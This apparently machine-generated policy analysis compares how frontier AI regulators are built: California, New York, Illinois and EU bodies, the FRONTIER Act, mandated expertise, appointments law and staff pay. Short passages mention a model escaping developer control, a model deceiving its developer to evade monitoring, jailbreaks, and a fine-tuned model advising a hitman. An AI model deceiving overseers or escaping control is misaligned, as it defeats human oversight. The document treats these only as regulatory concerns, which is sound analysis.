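# How Frontier AI Regulators Are Designed: Expertise Required by Law and Ties Between Agencies

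## Which bodies oversee frontier AI and what powers they have

Frontier AI regulation is the law and public administration that deals with the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. California enacted the first American state law of this kind in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have followed. The European Union has rules for general-purpose models inside its broader AI Act. The United Kingdom has a government institute that tests models but no statute on them, and the US Congress is considering several bills but has passed none. Each of these laws and bills has to name a body to receive the companies' reports, interpret them and act on them. Legislators have chosen bodies as different as a financial regulator and two emergency-management agencies, and how well these bodies do the job depends a good deal on who works there and what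 powers they have.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. Because "leading edge" is too vague for a court to apply, the American statutes set a threshold for the computing power used in training. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, for instance, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Computing power indicates little about how dangerous a model is, but a developer can work out before training starts whether the law will apply.

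These laws address catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. California and New York use nearly the same definition.

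### What developers know and governments do not

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Gillian Hadfield, 2026) points out that almost nobody outside the leading AI companies can study a frontier model the way a car regulator can study a car, by buying it, taking it apart, testing it and using publicly known physics to predict what a design change would do. The companies protect their most advanced work with trade secret law and confidentiality agreements, whereas many older industries relied on patents, which require inventors to publish how their inventions work. University and government researchers cannot rebuild the largest models in their own laboratories, so they cannot run the experiments that would settle arguments about them. Governments therefore know mostly what the companies have chosen to tell them. The models also have no fixed use and may turn up anywhere,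 unlike a program that reads X-rays, which is part of a medical device with a known maker and purpose.

The companies also do not fully understand their own models. A model's rules of behavior come from training rather than from programmers, and nobody can yet identify them with confidence by examining the model. Hadfield cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a publicly available model on examples of insecure computer code. The model then produced insecure code, but it also began advising people who were unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman. A disclosure law can at best give a government the knowledge the company has, and here the company would have had nothing to disclose until somebody ran the test. This is a good reason for governments to want staff who can test models themselves.

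Officials also cannot simply defer to the scientists, because leading scientists disagree. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton think AI poses an existential risk that calls for immediate government action, while LeCun thinks this is ridiculous. The problem may also be growing. In the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute says more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is getting harder to understand why they do what they do. Purser's institute campaigns for mandatory audits, so it has a stake in this claim, though the hitman example also suggests it.

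As a remedy, Hadfield proposed a national registry with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023. Developers would confidentially disclose each frontier model's size, the computing power and data used to build it, the tests they had run, and its known capabilities and risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a worker may legally work, so suspending a registration would quickly take the model off the market. The government would set up the registry before deciding what to regulate, and Hadfield hopes its staff would develop the expertise needed for a fuller regulator.

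### Regulators, testing institutes and who can abolish them

A regulator is a public body with legal power to make rules, demand information or impose consequences. A testing institute evaluates models but has no power to make or enforce rules. The difference matters most when a company refuses to cooperate. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, examine models that developers agree to hand over, and a developer that withdrew its agreement would break no law. A regulator can compel developers to provide information, but it may have no staff who understand it. Several regulatory designs are attempts to combine an institute's expertise and a regulator's powers in one organization.

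How a body can be abolished depends on who created it. Abolishing a body that a legislature created by statute takes another statute, but a president or minister can undo one that a predecessor created by executive decision. The Biden administration's executive order on AI placed some duties on developers, and the next administration rescinded it. CAISSI began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and had further troubles in 2026 under its present name.

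Most current federal oversight comes from the executive branch. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a White House order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary scheme for some developers to share models with the government before release. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord is also voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and it describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. If so, companies are waiting for approval that Congress has never required in a frontier AI law, and a later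 president could drop or tighten the practice without anyone else's consent.

Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Congress does have that authority, and the state bodies described below could lose much of their work if Congress used it.

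### Five parts of oversight quality

Whether a body is any good at oversight is really five questions, and a body can do well on one and badly on another.

*Detection* is whether the body finds out about a problem, through reports, whistleblowers or its own tests. *Correct judgment* is whether it interprets the evidence accurately. A regulator can err by allowing a dangerous model or by halting a harmless one. *Speed* is the time between the first sign of trouble and a decision. It also includes the time between passing a law and having a working office. New York's legislature, for example, passed its bill in June 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

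*Independence* is whether a body bases its decisions on the evidence or on what elected officials and AI companies want. Scholars call it capture when a regulator serves the industry instead of the public. *Accountability* is whether the body has to explain its decisions to a legislature, a court or the public, and whether any of them can correct it.

These qualities can conflict. Illinois, for example, exempts developers' incident reports from its freedom of information law. The exemption will probably make companies report more candidly, which helps detection. But outsiders will have little to judge the agency by until it publishes its first anonymized summary, due by January 2029.

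### Six bodies and their powers

The table is current as of December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws have been enacted and take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Body | Legal basis | Host agency | Make rules | Demand information | Fine | Stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 (2025) | None: an existing agency under the governor | Narrow: may recognize equivalent federal reporting rules | Receives compulsory reports; no general power to demand documents | No; the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation | No |
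| New York's frontier AI office | RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | Department of Financial Services | Yes | Receives compulsory reports; can add reporting duties by rule | $1,000 a day for filing failures; the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | SB 315 (2026) | None: an existing agency | No general power; sets filing forms and recognizes equivalent federal rules | Receives compulsory reports; can request the redacted audit report | $1,000 a day for filing failures; the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million | No |
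| EU AI Office | AI Act (2024) | European Commission | Limited: the Commission can change thresholds and approve codes of practice | Yes, including access to models for evaluation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes: can restrict, withdraw or recall |
| UK AI Security Institute | Executive decision | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No | No; voluntary access | No | No |
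| CAISSI | Executive decision | US Department of Commerce | No | No; voluntary access | No | No |

Unlike the EU, California, New York and Illinois give no one the power to take a model off the market. In all three states, the attorney general, a separately elected official, seeks the serious penalties. Developers in California and New York send incident reports to the office listed in the table. In Illinois they also send them to the attorney general, and both offices must review them. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million, while Illinois could win at most $1 million, or 0.005%, for a first violation.

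### The laws behind the table

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and served as a model for later laws. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, ordinarily within 15 days. The Act also protects employee whistleblowers. It mostly holds companies to their own commitments, and the state does not set a minimum level of safety for those commitments.

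New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, borrows much of that language. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final, amended version on March 27, 2026. Of the three states, only New York creates a new office to oversee frontier AI. The law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office may write regulations, including further reporting or publication requirements, such as for information after an incident. This power matters because the technology changes faster than legislatures meet. If the office finds it has been asking the wrong questions, it can change them itself, while its Californian counterpart would mostly have to go back to the legislature.

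Illinois came third, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The framework requirement and the Act's main novelty, a mandatory annual independent audit, begin on January 1, 2028. The article's timetable also puts incident reporting in 2028, but the Act's section on incidents contains no such delay, so that duty appears to start when the Act takes effect in January 2027. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected during the debate that private auditors would have to make highly subjective determinations. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states hold about 20% of the country's people and 40% of its AI market, which would make their common rules close to a national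 standard.

Illinois also has a requirement that partly resembles Hadfield's registry. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. New York has a similar filing requirement. The Illinois statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not what its models can do. The Illinois General Assembly gave the agency no express power to suspend a filing. A company with more than $500 million in revenue that operates without one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

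The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on August 2, 2026. The powers in the table formally belong to the Commission, which exercises them through the AI Office.

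### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would give the United States its first federal regulator for frontier models. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the July 2026 version. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules, receive incident reports and register developers. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and more than $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the Under Secretary licenses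 to judge whether the developer manages catastrophic risk adequately. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Ordinary violations would carry penalties of up to $1 million a day each. States could not impose new substantive obligations on transparency, audits or incident reporting.

The spending test is an improvement on the states' approach. A laboratory that has raised billions but sold little would escape the heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois, while the federal bill would cover it as long as it had some revenue. Another threshold provision looks like a mistake. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency when reviewing the thresholds, but allows the Under Secretary only to raise them. More efficient algorithms let developers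 reach a given capability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the thresholds, and only Congress could do that.

The sponsors' June draft, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), gave oversight functions to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as CAISSI was then called. Developers would have reported incidents to the center, and its director could have ordered extra audits, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains. This would have turned an existing testing institute into something like a regulator. The July bill instead gives those functions to an Under Secretary, a new official whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints.

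As of early December 2026, the FRONTIER Act is not close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative record from September, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action after the bill went to two House committees on July 23. On November 19, Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the outline of a revision under which federal law would set minimum requirements and more protective state laws would remain in force. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Nobody has settled who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the July bill, has not formally joined the revision, although Hashim and colleagues report that he and Trahan are still talking. Unfinished bills lapse when the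 present Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again.

Three competing bills, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and FRONTIER, would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block a dangerous model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government cap how fast a developer's models gain in capability. Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE the strongest of the three, but they object that most of it would not take effect for 18 months. They rate FRONTIER the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

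Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Any bill still needs the signature of a president who has encouraged the industry to police itself, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The route through the House is also undecided. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

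## Writing expertise into the statute

Mandated expertise is a statutory requirement that people with specified knowledge fill certain posts, seats or staff positions. A legislature can use it if it fears that its regulator will not understand frontier AI. Bills differ widely in how much expertise they require. California's legislature voted to reserve a board seat for a weapons expert, while the main federal bill creates a powerful post with no stated qualifications. A requirement does little unless someone can enforce it, and it can do harm if an empty seat stops the body from working or the listed fields go out of date.

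### Reserved seats in California's SB 1047

California's SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, passed the legislature in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The March version of the bill had no board. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it would have put a Frontier Model Division inside the state's Department of Technology to review developers' yearly safety certifications, issue standards, accredit outside certifiers, publish anonymized incident reports and advise the attorney general on violations. Many critics doubted that the division would have the expertise to regulate such a fast-moving technology, according to Maginative's *California's AI regulation bill heads to Assembly vote after major amendments* (2024).

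The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records the committee's June proposal to place the division under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. This did little to address the critics' worry. The July text of the California Legislature's *CA SB1047* gave one seat each to the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and left two without a description. These seats represented groups more than they required knowledge. A historian, for example, would have qualified as "a member of academia".

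The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, then abolished the division in August and enlarged the board to nine members. Nathan Calvin, who was a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that stakeholders had complained of "excessive institutional overhead". The existing Government Operations Agency took over the division's three most important jobs: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The final text of *SB 1047* set the board's membership as follows.

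| Seats | Who could fill them | Who would appoint | Senate confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "A member of the open-source community" | Governor | Yes |
| 1 | "A member of the artificial intelligence industry" | Governor | Yes |
| 1 | An expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Governor | Yes |
| 1 | "An expert in artificial intelligence safety" | Governor | Yes |
| 1 | An expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure | Governor | Yes |
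| 2 | Academics with expertise in AI | Speaker of the Assembly | No |
| 2 | No stated field | Senate Rules Committee | No |

The August amendments added expertise to the board and removed the specialist office beneath it. The Government Operations Agency would have drafted the regulations and guidance, which would have needed the board's approval to take effect. A board that can only approve or reject drafts depends heavily on the people who write them, and the bill set no qualifications for those people.

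The Senate could have enforced the requirements for the governor's five seats by rejecting nominees who did not meet them, but nobody would have checked the Speaker's two academics. Once members were appointed, enforcement would have fallen to the courts. A developer might have challenged a regulation by arguing that unqualified members had approved it, and California's attorney general can sue to remove somebody who holds a public office unlawfully. Either lawsuit would have been hard to win, because the bill did not define an AI safety expert by degree, publications or years of work. The industry's representative would have had to come from a company the law did not cover, because no member could have a financial interest in a company that the board regulated.

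Vacancies could have done more damage than weak appointments. The section creating the board had no rule on quorums or empty seats. California's default rule for groups of public officers suggests that a regulation needed votes from a majority of all nine seats. If so, a governor could have blocked every regulation by leaving five seats empty, because the legislature's appointees held only four. Members also served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so a governor could have replaced one expert with another over a single vote.

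Some of the listed fields would have gone out of date faster than others. Knowledge of nuclear weapons stays useful for decades, but "AI safety" has already split into specialties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of the leading companies, suggests separate endorsements for auditors in capability evaluation, in alignment (whether a model has the goals its developer intended) and in control (whether safeguards would hold if the model lacked those goals). One board member would have had to cover all three, and adding a seat would have required a new statute.

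In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom mainly objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people use them. The board was not the deciding issue. He then convened a working group of outside experts to propose a framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53, which these experts helped design, followed in 2025. It has no board, reserves no seats on any body that oversees developers, and does not require outside experts to administer it. Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions to the legislature but cannot adopt them.

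### A duty on the whole authority in Article 70

The European Union's AI Act requires organizations, rather than individuals, to have expertise. Under Article 70, each member state's authorities must have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available". The combined expertise of these staff must include "an in-depth understanding of AI technologies, data and data computing", and must also cover personal data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and existing standards and legal requirements.

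No one person has to have all of this expertise, which makes the duty easier to meet, but officials still have to combine it when they decide a case. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) studies sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. It calls building this capacity a formidable task, because officials must apply technical, regulatory and fundamental-rights expertise to the same complicated product. An authority whose computer scientist and human rights lawyer never work on the same case would still appear to comply with Article 70.

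The European Commission can enforce the duty by taking a member state to the EU's Court of Justice, but that takes years, and the government can dispute what "sufficient" means. The reporting duties may matter more in practice. Member states must reassess their authorities' competence and resources every year and report to the Commission every two years on whether the resources are adequate, so a shortage should at least become visible. A single resignation does not stop an authority from acting, whereas an empty seat might have in California. The required fields of expertise are also broad enough to go out of date slowly, although a government could satisfy "AI technologies" with people whose knowledge is ten years old.

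A legal duty to have expert staff does not guarantee that experts will apply, however. In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) compare three ways for a country to set up its authority. A new agency could attract specialists but would take a long time to create and might know little about particular industries. An existing regulator could start sooner but might consider AI only from the perspective of its own sector. The third option is a "competence center" inside an existing regulator, where computer scientists and lawyers form teams for particular cases. Novelli and colleagues think this offers the best balance for Germany, perhaps inside its banking or network regulator, but they expect difficulty in recruiting for technical posts.

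Article 70, the EU's most detailed expertise requirement, also has a large gap for frontier AI. It binds national authorities but not the AI Office in Brussels, which supervises general-purpose models, including the most capable ones. Article 64, which covers the Office, requires the Commission only to "develop Union expertise and capabilities in the field of AI". It doesn't list fields of expertise or set a minimum number of staff.

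### A general clause for the director in H.R. 9363

Some legislators require expertise of one person and describe it loosely. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a substitute text for H.R. 9363 dated June 22, would establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. No law codifies the responsibilities of the government's existing testing center, CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The new center would still be a testing institute, because the bill gives its director no regulatory, rulemaking or enforcement authority.

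The Secretary of Commerce, acting through an Under Secretary, would have to ensure that the director "has the experience and is qualified to provide advice and leadership" for the center's duties. Those duties make the requirement more specific. They include evaluating models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and improving defenses against named attacks such as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and theft of the model itself. A senator could therefore reasonably object to a director with no background in security or testing. The requirement would also stay current, because any change Congress made to the duties would change the qualifications needed.

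The requirement that the director have expertise is a very weak constraint. The officials who choose the director also judge whether the director qualifies. A company would struggle to show a court that an unqualified director had harmed it, since the center could not penalize anyone. Congress would learn about problems mainly from a yearly report, which must describe any gaps in talent that affect the center's work.

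Events in 2026 suggest that the clause in H.R. 9363 would do little to narrow the choice of who leads the center. The Commerce Department had planned to put a former Anthropic researcher in charge of the existing center, then called CAISI. In April it instead chose Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). A department spokesman cited Fall's "scientific leadership". The clause would have allowed either candidate, although one came from a company that builds frontier models and the other had run a large public research program.

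SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that Fall left and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. H.R. 9363 would give the Secretary three months from enactment to appoint the first director but sets no deadline for replacing one. A NIST director could therefore run the AI center for years while also running NIST.

### One line in the FRONTIER Act

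The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security would have far more power than that director, but the bill requires no qualifications for the post. In the bill text published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one line in the definitions creates the post and says only that the holder "shall be appointed by the Secretary" of Commerce. Unlike the department's other under secretaries, this official would not be nominated by the president or confirmed by the Senate. The omission may be left over from the June draft, which gave similar functions to the director of the testing center.

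The bill requires more expertise of private auditors than of the regulator. An auditor of a large developer must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An applicant for a license as an independent verification organization must describe its assessors' technical qualifications. The Under Secretary would decide whether those qualifications were good enough, but the bill does not require the Under Secretary to have technical qualifications.

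The statute would contain no qualification to enforce. Because the post would not require Senate confirmation, the Senate would lose its usual chance to question the person beforehand, though Congress could still hold hearings or withhold money. A vacancy would also matter more here than at a testing center, because the Under Secretary must issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and rules for licensing verification organizations within 180 days of enactment. The Secretary could leave the job to an acting official indefinitely, since the Federal Vacancies Reform Act's time limits cover only posts that require Senate confirmation.

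If a statute doesn't specify what expertise an official needs, it has no requirements that can go out of date, and a conscientious Secretary could hire the best person available even if that person's career is unusual. But the choice then depends entirely on one cabinet member's judgment.

### How far Congress can narrow the choice

The Constitution allows Congress to do better than this. Under the Appointments Clause, the president nominates principal officers and the Senate confirms them, but Congress may let a department head appoint "inferior officers". *Edmond v. United States* (1997) described these as officers whose work is directed and supervised by Senate-confirmed officials. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the members of a federal health task force were inferior officers because the health secretary could remove them at will and review their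 recommendations. By the same reasoning, the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would probably be an inferior officer, as long as the Secretary of Commerce can overrule the Under Secretary's decisions. A developer facing a penalty of $1 million a day would have good reason to challenge that status in court.

Congress can also set qualifications for the offices it creates. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court accepted reasonable and relevant qualifications, but not ones so narrow that they amount to "legislative designation". If only a few people meet the criteria, Congress has in effect made the appointment itself. The Court has never said how large the pool must be.

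Presidents tend to want a larger pool of eligible candidates than Congress does. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress required the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to have demonstrated ability in emergency management and at least five years of executive experience. President George W. Bush signed the law in 2006 but objected that it ruled out many of the people best qualified for the job. In practice, the Senate enforces such a clause by refusing to confirm nominees who do not meet it. By analogy, Congress could probably require five years of experience in testing or securing AI systems. Requiring the nominee to have led a safety team at a frontier developer would leave very few candidates and would be much easier to challenge.

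In a federal copy of California's board, the president or another executive official would also have to appoint the four members whom SB 1047 let legislative leaders appoint. The Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress may not appoint the members of a body that exercises executive power, a rule that does not bind the states.

These limits mainly protect the president's own choices. Both H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act leave the appointment to a department head, and the Court has long allowed Congress to attach conditions to such offices. So these limits do not explain why the FRONTIER Act has no qualification clause.

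### Leading scientists or adversarial overseers

If Congress added an expertise clause, it would have to decide what kind of expert to require. Some advocates want leading scientists. ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes a commission roughly balanced between the two parties in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. A board of experts under the commission could set capability thresholds and order dangerous models shut down, and a scientific group drawn from universities such as MIT, Harvard and Stanford would advise the board. The argument for leading scientists is that an official who cannot follow the research has to take a company's word for what it means.

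Work on auditing points toward a different kind of expert, one skilled in adversarial oversight. Such oversight means looking for failures and deception on the assumption that the evidence may be incomplete or misleading. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) covers audits of whether AI systems keep working properly under attack or in unusual conditions. It recommends teams that may combine machine learning, software engineering, cybersecurity, statistics, law or policy, auditing and knowledge of the industry concerned, with training in adversarial testing for those who need it. A team that lacks a relevant field should state how the gap limits its conclusions.

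A frontier AI model may itself be a source of misleading evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes that a federal center test models for deception and power-seeking. The FRONTIER Act treats a model's deception of its own developer to get around monitoring as a critical safety incident if it materially increases catastrophic risk. An official who receives such a report has to work out what else the developer missed and whether the model's later good behavior is genuine, which even a brilliant theorist may never have done.

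A regulator needs scientists if its officials are most likely to err by misunderstanding the science, and investigators and testers if they are most likely to err by trusting interested parties. For permanent staff, the second kind of error looks like the larger danger, because the American laws and bills rely on reports that companies write and auditors that companies hire. SB 1047's board nevertheless had two seats for academics and none for an auditor or investigator. Eminent scientists also disagree about the basic risk, as Bengio, Hinton and LeCun do, so appointing one of them as head would partly decide the policy in advance. They may be more useful on an advisory panel, where several views can be heard.

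*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds forecasting to the list of fields. It argues that regulators should study how the technology could change and build tests that can handle different kinds of progress. It expects companies to keep doing much of the most advanced testing themselves, with government staff skilled enough to audit it. Few drafters would think to reserve a seat for a forecaster, which is another reason to be wary of long lists of required fields.

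### Why officials would bother to learn

All these provisions concern expertise that people bring to the job. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) argue that officials have to learn much of their expertise on the job, and will do so only if the legislature gives them discretion to use it. They mean knowledge that is worth most inside government, such as mastery of an agency's records, procedures and policy details.

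Their mathematical model has a legislature, an official and two periods. In each period the legislature sets the official's discretion, meaning how far the official may move policy from the legislature's default. The outcome depends on the policy and on an uncertain factor, which the official can observe only after investing in expertise. "Zealots" care about the outcome, while "slackers" care only about their pay. By the second period, a private job pays more than the government. The legislature cannot tell the two types apart and cannot pay a bonus for expertise, but it can give more discretion to an official who has become an expert.

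Slackers never learn, and they leave after the first period. In simplified notation, a zealot learns and stays if:

(1 − pz)a + p(b − m) ≥ c

Here c is the cost of learning, p is the chance that an official who wants to stay can keep the job, z is the share of zealots among possible officials, and m is the pay an official gives up by staying. Both a and b measure how much better policy turns out, from the zealot's point of view, than if an uninformed newcomer made it. The gain is a when an informed official has a newcomer's limited discretion, and b when an informed official has a veteran's wider discretion.

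Suppose that c is 5, a is 3, b is 6, m is 2 and half of all possible officials are zealots. With a 90% chance of keeping the job, the left side is 5.25 and the zealot learns. If that chance drops to 50%, the left side falls to 4.25, which is less than c, so the zealot does not learn. If the legislature never widened the official's discretion, b would fall to 3. The left side could then never exceed 3, even with perfect job security, so the zealot needs both security and discretion to acquire expertise.

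The legislature must therefore choose between what Gailmard and Patty call a "regime of clerkship", in which officials have no discretion and learn nothing, and "politicized competence", in which experts stay but steer policy toward their own preferences. The model has neutral experts who carry out the legislature's wishes only if zealots want exactly what the legislature wants. Clerks are the better choice when a policy area is predictable or when officials' goals are too far from the legislature's.

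Frontier AI is among the most unpredictable policy areas, so the model supports giving its regulators discretion. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives reports, so its role looks close to clerkship. New York's office can write regulations, which gives its staff more reason to master the subject. The FRONTIER Act would give its Under Secretary wide discretion but no job security.

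Evidence from the US civil service fits the theory. Bertelli (2013), in *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, found that federal executives were more likely to plan to leave when their agency's senior executives had little influence over policy. Mark Richardson surveyed federal executives and found that those who saw their agency as politicized were more likely to leave and did less to build expertise. Moynihan, in *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, adds historical evidence that secure tenure led American officials to build skills especially valuable to government. The surveys do not prove that discretion creates expertise, because they show correlations and people who already want to leave may view their agency more negatively.

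The model fits AI less well in another respect. Gailmard and Patty set aside skills that are equally valuable elsewhere, because the labor market already rewards people for learning them. They also assume that expertise does not raise private wages enough for slackers to acquire it in order to leave. That assumption is doubtful for frontier AI, because officials who learn to evaluate frontier models become more attractive to the companies that build them. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extend such models to wages and promotion, and find that an agency needs quite different personnel policies when its staff's expertise is valuable in the private sector. Discretion may keep some committed experts in an AI regulator, but the regulator will also have to compete on pay.

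## Hiring, paying and funding technical staff

Even when a law sets excellent qualification requirements, a regulator can hire people who meet them only if someone approves the posts, the salaries are high enough for qualified people to accept, and funding is available every year. American legislators in 2026 wrote much less about these conditions than about what companies must report, and the main federal bill contains almost nothing on them.

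### Why the ordinary pay scale falls short

The US government pays most of its professional staff on the 15-grade General Schedule. Pay depends mainly on the job's grade and location, and much less on what the employee could earn elsewhere. In 2025 the maximum was $195,200 a year, even in the most expensive cities. Frontier developers can pay more than that in salary alone, and they also give employees shares, which agencies cannot do. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July 2026 that people with the skills to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

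Congress can exempt particular posts from the ordinary federal pay scale. Two of the bills discussed below would let the Secretary of Commerce hire scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal rules and pay them up to the Vice President's salary, which was officially $289,400 in 2025, 48% above the top of the ordinary scale. That would be too little to outbid other employers for a star researcher, but it would make the pay cut acceptable to more of the people who already want the job. The UK's AI Security Institute similarly adds a technical allowance to civil-service salaries, and its job advertisements in 2025 offered up to £145,000.

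Some experts accept lower pay to work in government. Transformer reported in July that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But an agency that depends on such people is vulnerable, because they come for the work and may leave if nobody acts on it.

### What the existing bodies have to spend

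CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from a group of House members, puts the total appropriation for its parent agency, NIST, at $1.85 billion, so CAISI's share was about half of 1%. NIST could have given CAISI even less, because the instructions from Congress, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, reserve "no less than" $55 million for NIST's work on AI but only "up to" $10 million of it for the center.

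Published funding figures for the center differ because they include different things. Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal pool for upgrading government technology. A loan of this kind can pay for computers but is poorly suited to funding permanent jobs.

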